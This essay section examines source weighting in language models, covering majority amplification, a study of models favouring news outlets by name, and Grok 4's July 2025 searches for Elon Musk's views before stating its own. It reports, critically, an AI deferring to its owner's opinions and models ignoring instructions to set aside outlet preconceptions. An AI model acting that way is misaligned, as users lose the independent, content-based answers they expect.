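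The method is harder to apply to opinions. In the experiment, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. That is a reasonable test for factual claims, such as whether somebody was a queen, but there is no established correct answer to whether a city should cap rents. If 70% of the documents on the subject favour caps, a site that favours them agrees with a randomly chosen document 70% of the time, while a site that opposes them agrees 30% of the time. A model that learned to weight sources by agreement would give more weight to the first site, and so amplify whichever view was already more common in the text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common prejudices, which can look well supported because so many documents repeat them.

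### Outlets that models already recognise

The names of newspapers appear many times in the training data of commercial models, whether or not documents are deliberately labelled. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these names affect which information models select to show people. It used 12 models from six companies. Most of the models were small, and all were from 2024 or 2025.

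In the direct version of the test, a model chose which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect version, it received two articles with the same content, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and chose which one to publish. The researchers varied the order and the pairings, and calculated how often each outlet won. If the choice depended only on content, each outlet would win about half the time.

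The larger models had stronger preferences between outlets. Across a set of outlets chosen for their political leanings, win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 8 for a small Qwen model. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets in a similar order. Khan and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same web text. Later training also affects how strong the preferences are. Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 19 points, but a DeepSeek model built on it had one of only 4.

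Some of the preferences were sensible. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the one labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when shown its name, but in only 53% when shown its handle on X. The direct questions also did not reliably predict what a model would do. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing articles.

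Khan and colleagues next used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. Most models picked left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the names, the models often chose by name instead of text, so they picked a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had little effect and sometimes increased the preference. The choices are poor evidence of a model's own politics because they partly reflect what it has learned about an outlet's reputation. A model may also rate an outlet as careful without favouring the views in its editorials.

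An outlet's name can strongly affect models, although some of the judges in Metales and colleagues' experiments ignored a note that several reports came from one source. A famous name may trigger associations the model learned from a lot of training text, whereas to use the note, the model has to reason about how the reports depend on each other.

Khan and colleagues tried to find where the preferences came from by counting documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The companies had not published their training text, so the researchers searched ten widely used corpora that probably overlap with it. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

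This rules out only a very simple explanation. Like the word counts from Google Books, these counts don't distinguish praise from criticism. They also depend on how often people write about an outlet. If one outlet appears in a million documents and 1,000 of them contain the phrase, while another appears in 10,000 and 100 of them contain it, the first has the higher count, but the phrase appears in only 0.1% of its documents, compared with 1% for the second. The preferences could still come from what people wrote about each outlet in the training text. They could also come from later training, as the difference between the Llama and DeepSeek models suggests.

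### Grok looks up its owner

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, reproduced this on his first attempt, which he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked whom the chatbot supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The log Grok displayed included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok then answered "Israel".

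Users saw the same behaviour on abortion and immigration, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). One log, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, contains the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". But Grok 4 did not always search for Musk's views. For one user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

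Grok gave Willison a version of its system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, that did not mention Musk. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It wrote that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also quotes a second change, made after Grok picked up a viral joke about its own name. In it, xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about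 its identity or preferences, and to avoid searching for them.

The logs and xAI's statement are good evidence that the searches took place. The reasons Grok gave in the logs are weaker evidence, since a model's written reasoning may not match what determines its answer. All of this happened through search at the time of answering, so the episode does not show that training had given Musk's opinions to Grok, or that his posts had an unusual weight in its training text.

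Grok's search of X does show that correct labels are not enough. Every post in the search carried Musk's name, so it was clear whose views they were, but Grok still used his opinion as a guide to its own. xAI's instruction at least concerns something users can check, because the log shows whether the model searches for Musk. A preference for certain outlets doesn't show up in the log, and Khan and colleagues' models kept theirs despite a similar instruction.

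### Choosing the weights

Labels let a developer estimate separately how common a view is on each site. To combine the results, the developer needs a weight for every site:

overall share = Σ (weight of site × share of the site's text that expresses the view)

Suppose a corpus has three sources on rent caps, and on each site everyone writes the same amount:

| Site | Share of all text | Writers | In favour |
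|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords' news site | 60% | 10 | 10% |
| Tenants' forum | 30% | 890 | 80% |
| Newspaper letters page | 10% | 100 | 50% |

Weighting by amount of text gives 35% in favour, counting each site equally gives 47%, and counting each writer equally gives 76%. The figures differ even though the labels are correct in all three calculations and a model could have learned every site's opinions perfectly. None of the figures includes people who wrote nothing.

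Metadata conditioning, as Gao and colleagues used it, produces a model that weights sites by how much text they contribute. In the labelled part of training, the model learns what each site publishes. In the cooldown, it predicts documents without source labels, and it does this best by weighting each site by its share of the text. If a user asks about rent caps without giving a web address, that mixture would shape the answer, as would any later training.

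The cooldown might also be a convenient time to change how much each site counts. A developer could choose the cooldown documents so that each site counted in proportion to its number of writers, or to the size of the population group it best represents, while still using all the text in the labelled part of training. Testing whether 10% of training is enough to shift the model's unlabelled answers would take little compute on a small model. The developer would also have to find out how many people write for each site and how they differ from everyone else, which a web address does not reveal.

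For some questions, weights based on counting people would be inappropriate. Careful studies should count for more than popular opinion on whether rent caps reduce the supply of housing, but tenants should be the main source on what tenants fear. With labels, a model could in principle answer each question from different sources, but the developer or user still has to decide which sources should count.
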